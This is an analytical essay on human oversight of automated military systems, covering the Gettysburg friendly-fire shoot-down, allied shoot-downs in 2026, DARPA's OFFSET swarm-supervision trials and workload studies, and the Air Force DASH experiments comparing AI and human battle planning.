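To stop a mistaken engagement, someone has to notice the error and reach a person with the authority to stop it. That person has to give the order, and the crew at the weapon has to hear it and act. On the Gettysburg, the second launch allowed about 40 seconds for all of this. Saving the first jet would have been harder, because after the launch the crew would have had to make the missile miss or destroy it in flight.

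In the same minute that the ship fired, the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what the staff had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But according to TWZ, people either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them. The battle watch captain, who supervised the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

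Those five minutes of silence probably did not cause the loss of the first jet. Both launches were over within about a minute, so even a commander who reacted in two minutes would have been too late to stop either. The silence mattered more for the third aircraft, because while it lasted, nothing from the carrier would have prevented another launch.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators nevertheless found the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at RAND, told the publication that superiors have to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. Forty seconds is not much time for that, but the carrier's approach controllers already knew about the first jet, and the cruiser had announced by radio which track it was engaging. A staff member who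 was comparing those two pieces of information before the launch might have needed only one word to intervene, but one who began checking after the explosion would have had almost no time left.

### Why landing jets looked like missiles

The faulty equipment would have done less harm if the people on watch had known about it. In the week before the shoot-down, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day. There were five more failures and resets in the last five hours. The crew reported none of these up the chain of command, although the group's standing orders required working IFF. Shortly before the shots, a new shift took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although,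 according to the report, "multiple data points" should have marked them as friendly.

The new shift believed that the equipment worked, so it had no reason to discount a missing reply. This was functional desynchronisation within one crew, because the two shifts made different assumptions about the same screen.

The crew also had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar for the helicopter's approach until shortly before the engagements, and the E-2D overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025 that an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the coverage went down. He said the crew labelled the jet an incoming missile when the radar picked it up again. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released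 its report, so the earlier reply is uncertain. But his sequence would explain why the crew "detected" jets at 23.23 that had been flying with the group for some time.

Late detection also left less time to decide. Earlier that evening, the E-2D had reported tracks at 175 nautical miles, a distance a missile flying at 500 knots would cover in 21 minutes. That would have been enough time to telephone the carrier, check the flight plan and wait for another radar sweep. Tracks that first appear close to the ship leave perhaps a minute or two, so the time available for human judgement depends partly on how well the sensors and links are working.

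Planning had not prepared the crew well to fill these gaps from memory. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air defence brief, and not every unit received it. According to Shukla, members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the missile defence side attending the rehearsal. The Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters, the zones that fighters and missiles would share, and the ranges at which one would hand over targets to the other. When commanders then gave strike jets new defensive tasks, the crew had to fit the change into a plan they had barely seen.

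They also had little experience working with the strike group. The cruiser had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. One strike group official told investigators that their combined training had moved from one item to the next, with no time to try a different approach when something failed. He would have liked a group exercise longer than two days.

### The captain and the software

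The investigation held Hodges mainly responsible. It found that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to him, and that firing was neither reasonable nor prudent. He had low situational awareness, his team could not help him regain it, and he had no control over some of the earlier decisions that constrained him. The investigation also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots.

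That last finding covers the whole group and does not mean that one person had all the facts. The lawyer saw friendly tracks, the approach controllers knew about the first jet, and earlier operators on the cruiser knew that the IFF was failing. A commander is responsible for bringing such knowledge together, but Hodges had about a minute to do so for these two tracks. He had weeks to learn how unreliable his equipment was, so the criticism seems fairest on that point. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group.

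Eyer had warned that the Navy would blame a "sacrificial captain" and leave wider faults uncorrected. He claimed the ship's command software had arrived with defects nobody had disclosed to the crew. IFF replies, electronic warfare reports and the aircraft's own Link 16 position reports could all get stuck in the software. An operator who recognised the jet by its radar emissions apparently pressed a button to report this, but the message never got through.

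Later disclosures support part of Eyer's account. When the Navy released the report, an official said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The fighting, which involved more than 30 warships, had exposed several software faults in Aegis, the automated system that tracks targets and controls weapons on American cruisers and destroyers. The Navy said it had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. It also started 15 training initiatives. These disclosures do not confirm Eyer's description of individual messages getting stuck or show that software alone caused the loss.

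The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has declined to say whom it disciplined.

### Why human approval did not help

The Gettysburg had human oversight at every point where a cautious designer might want it. The captain and his officers were in the loop and considered each target before firing. The admiral and his battle watch captain were on the loop, with authority to forbid a shot. No public account of the investigation suggests that the ship's computer decided to fire.

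Human approval adds safety only if the person knows something the machine does not. Suppose, for illustration, a computer labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile. An officer who checks every label against a separate source and catches nine errors in ten would reduce the mistakes to one in 1,000. If he only reads the computer's own display, he may catch none. The Gettysburg was close to this second case. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised sailors up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

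One of the checks was automatic. According to Eyer, the ship queries a target's Mode 5 before any missile launch, and the system prevents the crew from firing at an aircraft that replies correctly. If so, working software would have blocked the captain's order, which makes the case weak evidence for simply giving people more control over machines. The human and automatic checks both depended on receiving the same reply.

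Shukla recommends tighter control from above whenever IFF or data links are known to be failing, because command by negation assumes that everyone can see the battle clearly. Tighter control would somewhat delay the response to real missiles, several of which had come that same night. A narrower rule might avoid most of that delay. The ship could report its IFF fault, and the group could then require a call to the carrier before anyone fired at a track near the carrier's landing route. But this rule only works if the ship reports the fault, which the Gettysburg did not do.

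### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It puts the incident at 11.03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, which was 7.03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

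It is less certain what fired at the jets. The Wall Street Journal, citing three anonymous people familiar with initial accounts, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three with three missiles. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible, because one F-15E had lost its tail fins and all the crews had survived, which suggested small missiles fired from behind. Such missiles, if heat-seeking, could also have reached the jets without warning.

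New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* instead described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame, but it offers no good evidence that either a Patriot or AI was responsible. The report about the F/A-18 is somewhat stronger because its sources are identifiable, though anonymous, and its account fits the visible damage.

Some later accounts state as fact that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the jets. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) did so in May, identifying the fighter as an F/A-18, while summarising a list that congressional researchers had compiled from public sources. A later version of that list, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), covers events up to September and cites only CENTCOM's statement of 2 March for these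 losses. No completed investigation appears to be public.

If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot mistook three friendly jets for enemy aircraft in quick succession, and nobody stopped him after the first. CENTCOM gives one time for all three losses, which suggests a stop order would have had very little time to reach him. But the public record does not show what the pilot saw, whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries, or who had cleared anyone to fire.

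### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. Iranian officials said that another American aircraft had hit it. Two days later, CENTCOM gave the first public American explanation, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched drones and missiles towards shipping and American forces.

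The F-16's pilot is in good condition and a full investigation is under way. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything directly hit the jet. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cites an anonymous American official who said American forces had fired on it.

The Pentagon announced the same day that it would use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire" for any such incident. The new term leaves the cause open. The other aircraft's crew may have mistaken the F-16 for a drone, in which case the problem was probably in the shared picture. Or they may have fired at a real drone and the missile followed the wrong target, in which case the problem might be the weapon. News reports of CENTCOM's statement do not specify the other aircraft's type or service,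 or whether it had a pilot aboard.

### One service, two services or two countries

All these shoot-downs happened during or soon after missile or drone attacks, when crews expected more. They differ in who could have corrected the mistake beforehand and who could have stopped the shooting.

In the Gettysburg case, one admiral commanded both the ship that fired and the jets it fired at. He could have kept the cruiser with the group for longer, made its crew attend the planning, or demanded reports on its IFF. Shukla argues that the lesson is to put airspace control and air defence under a single authority. The admiral already was that authority, though different people ran the two functions below him. So unity of command was not enough without a common plan and people who had practised it together.

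Mistakes between services, as when Army Patriots shot down a Navy jet in 2003, are harder to prevent because the services train and equip their forces separately. A joint commander can at least order both to stop firing. The F-16's loss may belong in this group, depending on which service flew the other aircraft.

The shoot-downs over Kuwait involved two governments. American commanders could not simply order a Kuwaiti pilot or missile crew to cease fire, the way the Truman's admiral could order his own cruiser. Unless the two countries had arranged a direct channel, an American controller who saw the mistake would have had to reach a Kuwaiti counterpart, who would then have contacted whoever was shooting. No public source shows what arrangement existed that morning. Allies therefore have more to settle in advance, including IFF codes, safe routes and who may call off whose weapons.

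Business Insider reports that earlier, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an allied American MQ-9 Reaper drone. A technical fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

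## One person supervising a swarm: the OFFSET field exercises

The officers in the shoot-downs had too little time to judge one or two tracks, whereas someone in charge of a hundred robots may have many that need attention at once. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studied this problem from 2017 to 2021 in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The programme aimed to let a small infantry unit send up to 250 air and ground robots into a city. Unlike a Patriot battery, these robots were autonomous platforms that planned their own routes. They carried Bluetooth transmitters instead of weapons.

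Timothy Chung, the programme's manager, said he did not want hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). He thought that what engineers had learned from controlling one robot or five would not scale to 100.

### A mock town and several hundred robots

DARPA held six field exercises, the last in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The swarm had to scout a mock town, find an important target and secure it. The town was about 300 metres across, with trees, power lines and some 45 buildings. Organisers put up about 1,900 printed codes, similar to QR codes, which the robots' cameras read as bombs, hostile fighters, civilians, medics or clues. Bluetooth devices beside some of the codes could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon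 its task until a medic revived it.

The contractors Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm. Northrop's team brought 158 quadcopters, 97 ground rovers and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one operator controlled 174 of these robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon's team used rovers and quadcopters costing about $750 to $3,900 each, and added simulated vehicles that its commander handled exactly like real ones.

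C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. That may overstate what one person controlled, because the team's largest recorded shift, with 140 physical robots in the launch area, had two commanders, who deployed 110 vehicles. Both contractors had planned to attempt more than 200, according to Roque (2021).

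The "one operator" had a supporting team. Northrop's operator worked beside a commander, who decided what the swarm should do, and an engineer, who monitored the network and the robots' condition. A field operations officer and eight or nine other people launched, recovered and repaired the machines. Raytheon's team also had people to change batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes in the air, and to tell the commander which building to search next. The exercise therefore tested whether one person could issue all of a swarm's orders, which is easier than running the swarm alone.

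### What the commander ordered and what the robots worked out

Northrop's operator sketched orders on a map with a mouse. Raytheon's commander stood in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could point a hand controller at a robot to see its battery level, task and planned route, or at a building to open a menu of orders for that building.

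In DARPA's sporting analogy for the division of labour, the mission was the game and the swarm's tactics were the plays, with each robot's behaviours and skills below them. The commander mostly chose the tactics. Raytheon's team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander launched it in stages, then added orders as information came in. Typical orders were to survey the outside of a building, seal off an area or return to the launch site.

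A central program called the dispatcher chose suitable robots near the task, unless the commander named particular ones. Each robot then planned its own route around obstacles. For some tasks, the robots shared their locations and avoided each other without the dispatcher's help. A quadcopter with a low battery could hand its job to a replacement, and a neutralised one flew home. Robots that blocked each other tried to find a way out. If the jam lasted, the commander could order a "nudge", which moved a robot a set distance so that it could plan again. In Northrop's system, the robots bid for tasks in a kind of auction.

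In one of Northrop's missions, the operator needed only nine orders and 14 sketched points, lines and areas to send out every available robot. A swarm of 100 detected 600 of the printed codes in about 20 minutes. But Northrop's rovers could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase. These results are therefore good evidence about using large swarms to search a town, but much weaker evidence about using them to fight there.

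### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, monitored the Raytheon team's two commanders over 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100 that combined mental, physical, speech, hearing and visual demands. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate the work, stress and fatigue.

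Of 12,181 usable workload scores, 377 (3.1 per cent, although the paper gives 3.2) were in the overload range. The average score was 46.6, and overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the supervision of complex systems, cites the same study as evidence that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both readings are fair, because the average covers long quiet stretches as well as short periods of overload.

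One period of heavy workload came on 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors and the team wanted to launch all 91 physical robots at once. The commander normally let the robots clear their own jams after a mass launch. With visitors watching, the commander intervened early, and 16 per cent of the workload scores in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The day's highest score came while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still stuck and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been neutralised.

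Overload depended less on the number of robots than one might expect. The exercise's longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when network failures had kept almost every robot on the ground and the same commander was struggling to get orders through. Later in that shift, the team switched to simulated vehicles, and the commander's scores mostly stayed normal with more than 100 of them on tasks. The team's other commander was overloaded for about 9 per cent of one session with 26 simulated vehicles, but for less than 1 per cent of a session with 80 earlier that day.

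Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one added to their workload, and one reported feeling "red lined" when doing it continually. They had to do this when the dispatcher could not identify which robots were safe to use. In one shift it would assign real and simulated aircraft alike, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. At another point, the network lagged so much that the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, but the team kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," said the commander afterwards, who still had full authority over the swarm but could not tell what an order would do to it.

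The workload figures are rough. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017, so their figures are a poor guide to an ordinary soldier's workload, and the teams planned to train soldiers only at a later Army event. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload, probably a large part of this job, with values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter failed in every shift. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical workload look higher than it was, which may be one reason they rated their own workload at only 33 on average.

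A low score does not prove good supervision either. A commander may be relaxed because she trusts the automation too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and has stopped checking it. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution".

### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. Taranta and colleagues trace the measure to Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. In its simple form:

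fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works, the operator can give six others 20 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs her again, so she can manage seven robots.

This assumes that the robots need her attention one at a time. In practice, a robot may have to wait while she finishes with another one or tries to remember what this one was doing. An extended version of the formula adds this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 20 seconds, the fan-out becomes 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1, or four.

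Waiting time also grows as robots join the queue, and average figures can hide this. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from tests of a single robot that ten would take up between 8.5 and 31 per cent of an operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. At the 31 per cent level, if the robots needed help independently of each other, two or more would need it at the same time about 4 per cent of the time.

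But robots in the field often fail together. On 17 November, one model of quadcopter began falling almost immediately after launch, probably because of the wind. The display was receiving no position data, and the commander could not issue orders until it did. The recall began six minutes after the launch. The commander could not stop the swarm in time, so it failed the third condition of the working definition of C2 integrity.

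Measured fan-outs, the number of robots one person can handle, are usually small. *Plan or not* (2014) found that in a search and rescue task, one person could handle 2.3 robots that made their own plans and 1.7 that did not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite work that puts the range at eight to 12.

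### Giving orders to groups

OFFSET's operators exceeded these numbers by giving one order to many robots. If a 20-second order moves a group of 25, the operator spends less than a second on each robot. If each group can then work alone for 120 seconds, as the single robot did above, the formula gives a limit of seven groups, or 175 robots, which happens to be almost exactly the number that Northrop's operator controlled. The limit applies to groups rather than robots, provided that the software can divide up the work and no robot needs individual help.

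A commander supervising a swarm loses sight of individual robots. For example, a commander could see that ten aircraft were surveying a building without knowing why three of them were late. Raytheon's display gave robots on the same task the same colour and showed details only for the one the commander pointed at. It also filtered out finds it ranked as less relevant. Live video had proved of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry much of it, and robots inside buildings lost contact altogether.

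When that reason matters, the commander has to handle robots one at a time again, and the old limit returns. One of Raytheon's commanders said that whenever they could not rely on automatic allocation, they were "stuck in the mud" and unable to think at a higher level. In the example, an operator who can supervise 175 robots when things go well can help only seven of them if they all need individual attention.

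### Experiments in 2026

More recent experiments still find a limit of about ten when people try to follow individual aircraft. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised building inspections by up to 15 simulated drones, using a mixed reality headset that showed a miniature of the site, much like OFFSET's. They kept track of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more, their mental load rose and they switched to waiting for alerts. Waiting for alerts can work if the software recognises every problem that needs one, but a pilot who relies on them is less likely to notice a problem the software misses.

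Swarms also change size as robots fail or rejoin. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight between clips. When the swarm shrank by only two, people tended to report at least as much workload as viewers who had seen no change, an effect Hunt and colleagues call a workload residue. Watching short clips at home is very different from commanding a mission, but the result suggests that a commander who is steadily losing robots may not feel much relief from having fewer to watch. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size, because the limit depends heavily on the task and the interface.

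*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) also supports indirect control. People had to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They got about 20 in by working through a helper robot that acted like a sheepdog, and about 10 by teleoperation.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence from 2026 consists mostly of announcements. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a single-operator system, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that an Israeli manufacturer says it has demonstrated one. In January the Pentagon began the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a project meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet on land, at sea or in the air. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), an article by the Russian state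 outlet Sputnik that quotes an American statement, says results will follow when the programme ends. These announcements show that armed forces and companies want such systems, but they are poor evidence of how an operator copes when the network fails.

### Two swarms in one town

OFFSET came closest to a joint operation on its last two days, when both contractors' swarms used the town at once. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists "combined collaborative operations" with more than 300 robots among the programme's achievements. Adams and colleagues describe less collaboration. DARPA gave each team its own part of the town, and the teams had no direct communication. Raytheon's display showed where the other swarm's robots were but not what they were doing. One commander recalled that "we largely ignored the [other] team".

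This is evidence that dividing an area lets two swarms share a town with little extra work for their commanders, at least while nothing has to cross the boundary. Even then, the incoming position data from the other swarm made Raytheon's display slower to respond. Adams and colleagues expect that mixing the swarms would have raised the commanders' workload, because they would have had to keep telling the robots apart. In a real operation the swarms might have to mix, for example if a target fled from one half of the town to the other.

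In the final shift, Raytheon's two commanders also shared their own swarm, one taking the west side and the other the east. They worked in the same room and trusted each other, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. One found this easier than commanding alone. The other found it harder, partly because it was not always clear whose order had caused something near the boundary. In the last few minutes, both were sending robots to the east side and coordinating by talking. The system's log did not record which commander had issued each order, information that investigators would need after an accident in a joint operation.

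Commanders from two services would probably have a harder time than these two colleagues, who had worked on the same software for four years. They might be miles apart, with different displays and different rules about what their robots may do. The fan-out formula leaves out the time they spend talking to each other, although both of Raytheon's commanders said communicating with other people added to their work. In the example, one round of attention to seven groups takes 140 seconds. If calls to another service take up 40 of those seconds, the operator has time for only five groups, and the 50 robots in the other two go unsupervised.

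A better test of joint control would put swarms from two services in the same streets with overlapping tasks. One commander would then try to have one of the other's robots stopped, and the organisers would measure how long it took.

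## AI planning against human planners: the US Air Force DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that helped decide what work to do, whereas OFFSET's software only divided up work that a commander had already chosen. It held three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which AI tools and military operators worked on the same kinds of simulated battle problem. The tools drafted options and plans, and people made the final decision. The tools produced answers far sooner than the people did, and in the third experiment the best of them also made far fewer mistakes.

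### One decision at a time

The experiments follow an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that 13 of these belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight, and that each feeds into the next. One decision is whether an object should become a target. Another is which available weapon is best for it. The next is how to build a course of action around that weapon, including any tankers, jammers or reconnaissance aircraft the attack needs.

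Each 2025 sprint focused on one of those three decisions. Operators first ran a scenario with their usual tools while programmers watched, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The programmers then wrote software for that decision during the two-week event and tested it in further simulations, with advice from the operators.

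DASH 1, held in April, covered the first decision. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the tools cut average decision time sevenfold and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors comparable to those of humans. But the American and Canadian crews worked without AI first, then with it on a similar scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

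### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH 2, in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

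Two officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, described a sixteen-fold speed-up in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither man explained how the Air Force had timed the planning.

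Ohlund also said that the software's error rate was similar to human planners', and that a single correction would have raised one tool's valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Claude instead stressed that some plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. A human planner would have thought of the weather without being told, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the sprints, said that some experiments had produced such errors because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data.

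So the software could match people's error rate and still make different errors that are hard to spot. Choosing the wrong sensor is less obvious than sending tanks on an air mission, and only someone who knows the weapon would notice it.

That is a particular problem for joint planning. The DASH 2 scenario included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, but the operators came from the Air Force. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to use other services' systems fully. The software is therefore most useful when it suggests options that an operator like him would have missed, but he is least able to check those options. He might well notice that a plan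 uses an infrared weapon in cloud, but not know that a particular destroyer cannot leave the ships it is guarding.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, along with software teams from six companies and one from the Air Force. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. The operators had one hour for problems that involved air, sea, space and cyber operations.

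People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ran from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of how well each missile and jammer was likely to work. Real performance figures are classified, and clearing new software to use them might take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. They also added the weather by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a method known as "white carding".

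The tools produced plans in under a minute, and the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans passed. These figures come from the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges or says whether they knew which plans a machine had written. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes a forerunner sprint in September 2024, at which officials considered speed, correctness and completeness (whether the software had accounted for every available asset). If the DASH 3 judges used a similar test, it would have suited software that could hold a whole spreadsheet in memory.

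The comparison is also between the best of seven tools and the human operators in general. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would have been fairer. The official account gives no viability figures for the other six tools and does not report how many plans the judges assessed.

Ohlund added his own caveats in an interview with Breaking Defense. Most participants had trained for air operations, and he had deliberately taken them "outside of their comfort zone" and put them under stress. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Unlike the computer, he said, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

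The winning software also needed a lot of help from its developers, who put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. Its time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a real campaign, someone would have to redo at least part of it whenever the data changed.

A joint war would also confront tired people with unfamiliar problems, so DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can draft plans quickly for such people when its data are in order. It is much weaker evidence that software plans better than an experienced joint staff working with its own systems. It also does not show that the developers had fixed the fault from DASH 2, because weather entered the exercise only as events that the organisers announced.

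Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### One step in thirteen

Drafting a course of action is one of the 13 battle management decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each decision takes 19 minutes and a crew makes them one after another, for a total of 247 minutes. If software cuts one step to a minute, the total falls to 229 minutes, a saving of about 7 per cent. Making that step instantaneous would save only one more minute. The parts of a job that have not been sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

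Now suppose that software does 11 of the steps in a minute each, and that people keep two: the commander's approval and the agreement of another service whose forces the plan needs. The total drops to 49 minutes, five times as fast as before. People account for 38 of those minutes, so better software could save at most another 11. If the other service takes 40 minutes to agree instead of 19, the total rises to 70, and the extra 21 minutes of waiting are longer than all the software steps combined.

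The steps in a real planning cycle differ in length, and automating a long one saves more time. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examine the cycle that American joint headquarters use to plan a day's air operations, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. Working out which aircraft will fly which missions, and in what order, seems to take 12 to 18 of those hours. They think software could produce a schedule in minutes and that, with review and revision, the work might take a few hours. If it took three, that would save 9 to 15 hours, or 12 to 21 per cent of the cycle. Writing the orders could also become almost automatic, leaving only the time that people need to review and approve them.

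Commanders would welcome this. One of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks get frustrated in 2003 because new priority targets had to wait three or four days. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, since much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The DASH 3 winner had solved a small version of the same problem by hand.

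### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force tested three of the 13 decisions in sequence, using different companies' tools and a program that passed data between them. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software.

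A five- or six-fold gain is large, but much smaller than the drop from 19 minutes to one minute that DASH 3 reported for a single step. The tasks were different, and the five- or six-fold figure is one officer's impression after a week of practice. Still, the arithmetic above predicts a smaller gain when people stay involved in a longer chain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that his team was still analysing the data.

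In a later DASH experiment in July, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew through more ambiguous problems, in which the rules of engagement changed as the crew worked. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the services' decision-making problems were much the same, but gives no times or viability rates.

The May event was the first in the series with active participants from a second American service, the Space Force, which belongs to the same department as the Air Force. Army and Navy officers have not yet taken part, so a crew could assign a simulated destroyer to a task with no one from the Navy there to refuse. The experiments have tested how fast software can propose a joint plan without testing how long the services take to agree on one.

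### Waiting for a signature

Ohlund acknowledges the need for that agreement, saying that an Air Force battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect". The software therefore prepares options for the commander who does, and when it drafts them faster, that commander receives more requests.

DASH 2's crews faced about 20 problems an hour. If the plan for each one needed the consent of the same officer in another service, and she took five minutes over each, she could deal with 12 in an hour. Eight requests would be waiting at the end of the hour, and she would answer the last of them 40 minutes later, by which time the target might have moved. A human crew taking 19 minutes over each plan would send her about three requests an hour, leaving her time to telephone someone about each. If the software also redrafted every plan that went out of date while it waited,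 her queue would grow even faster.

A commander could save time by approving plans without studying them. But even if 97 per cent of plans work, as in DASH 3, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of 20 plans will fail, assuming failures are independent.

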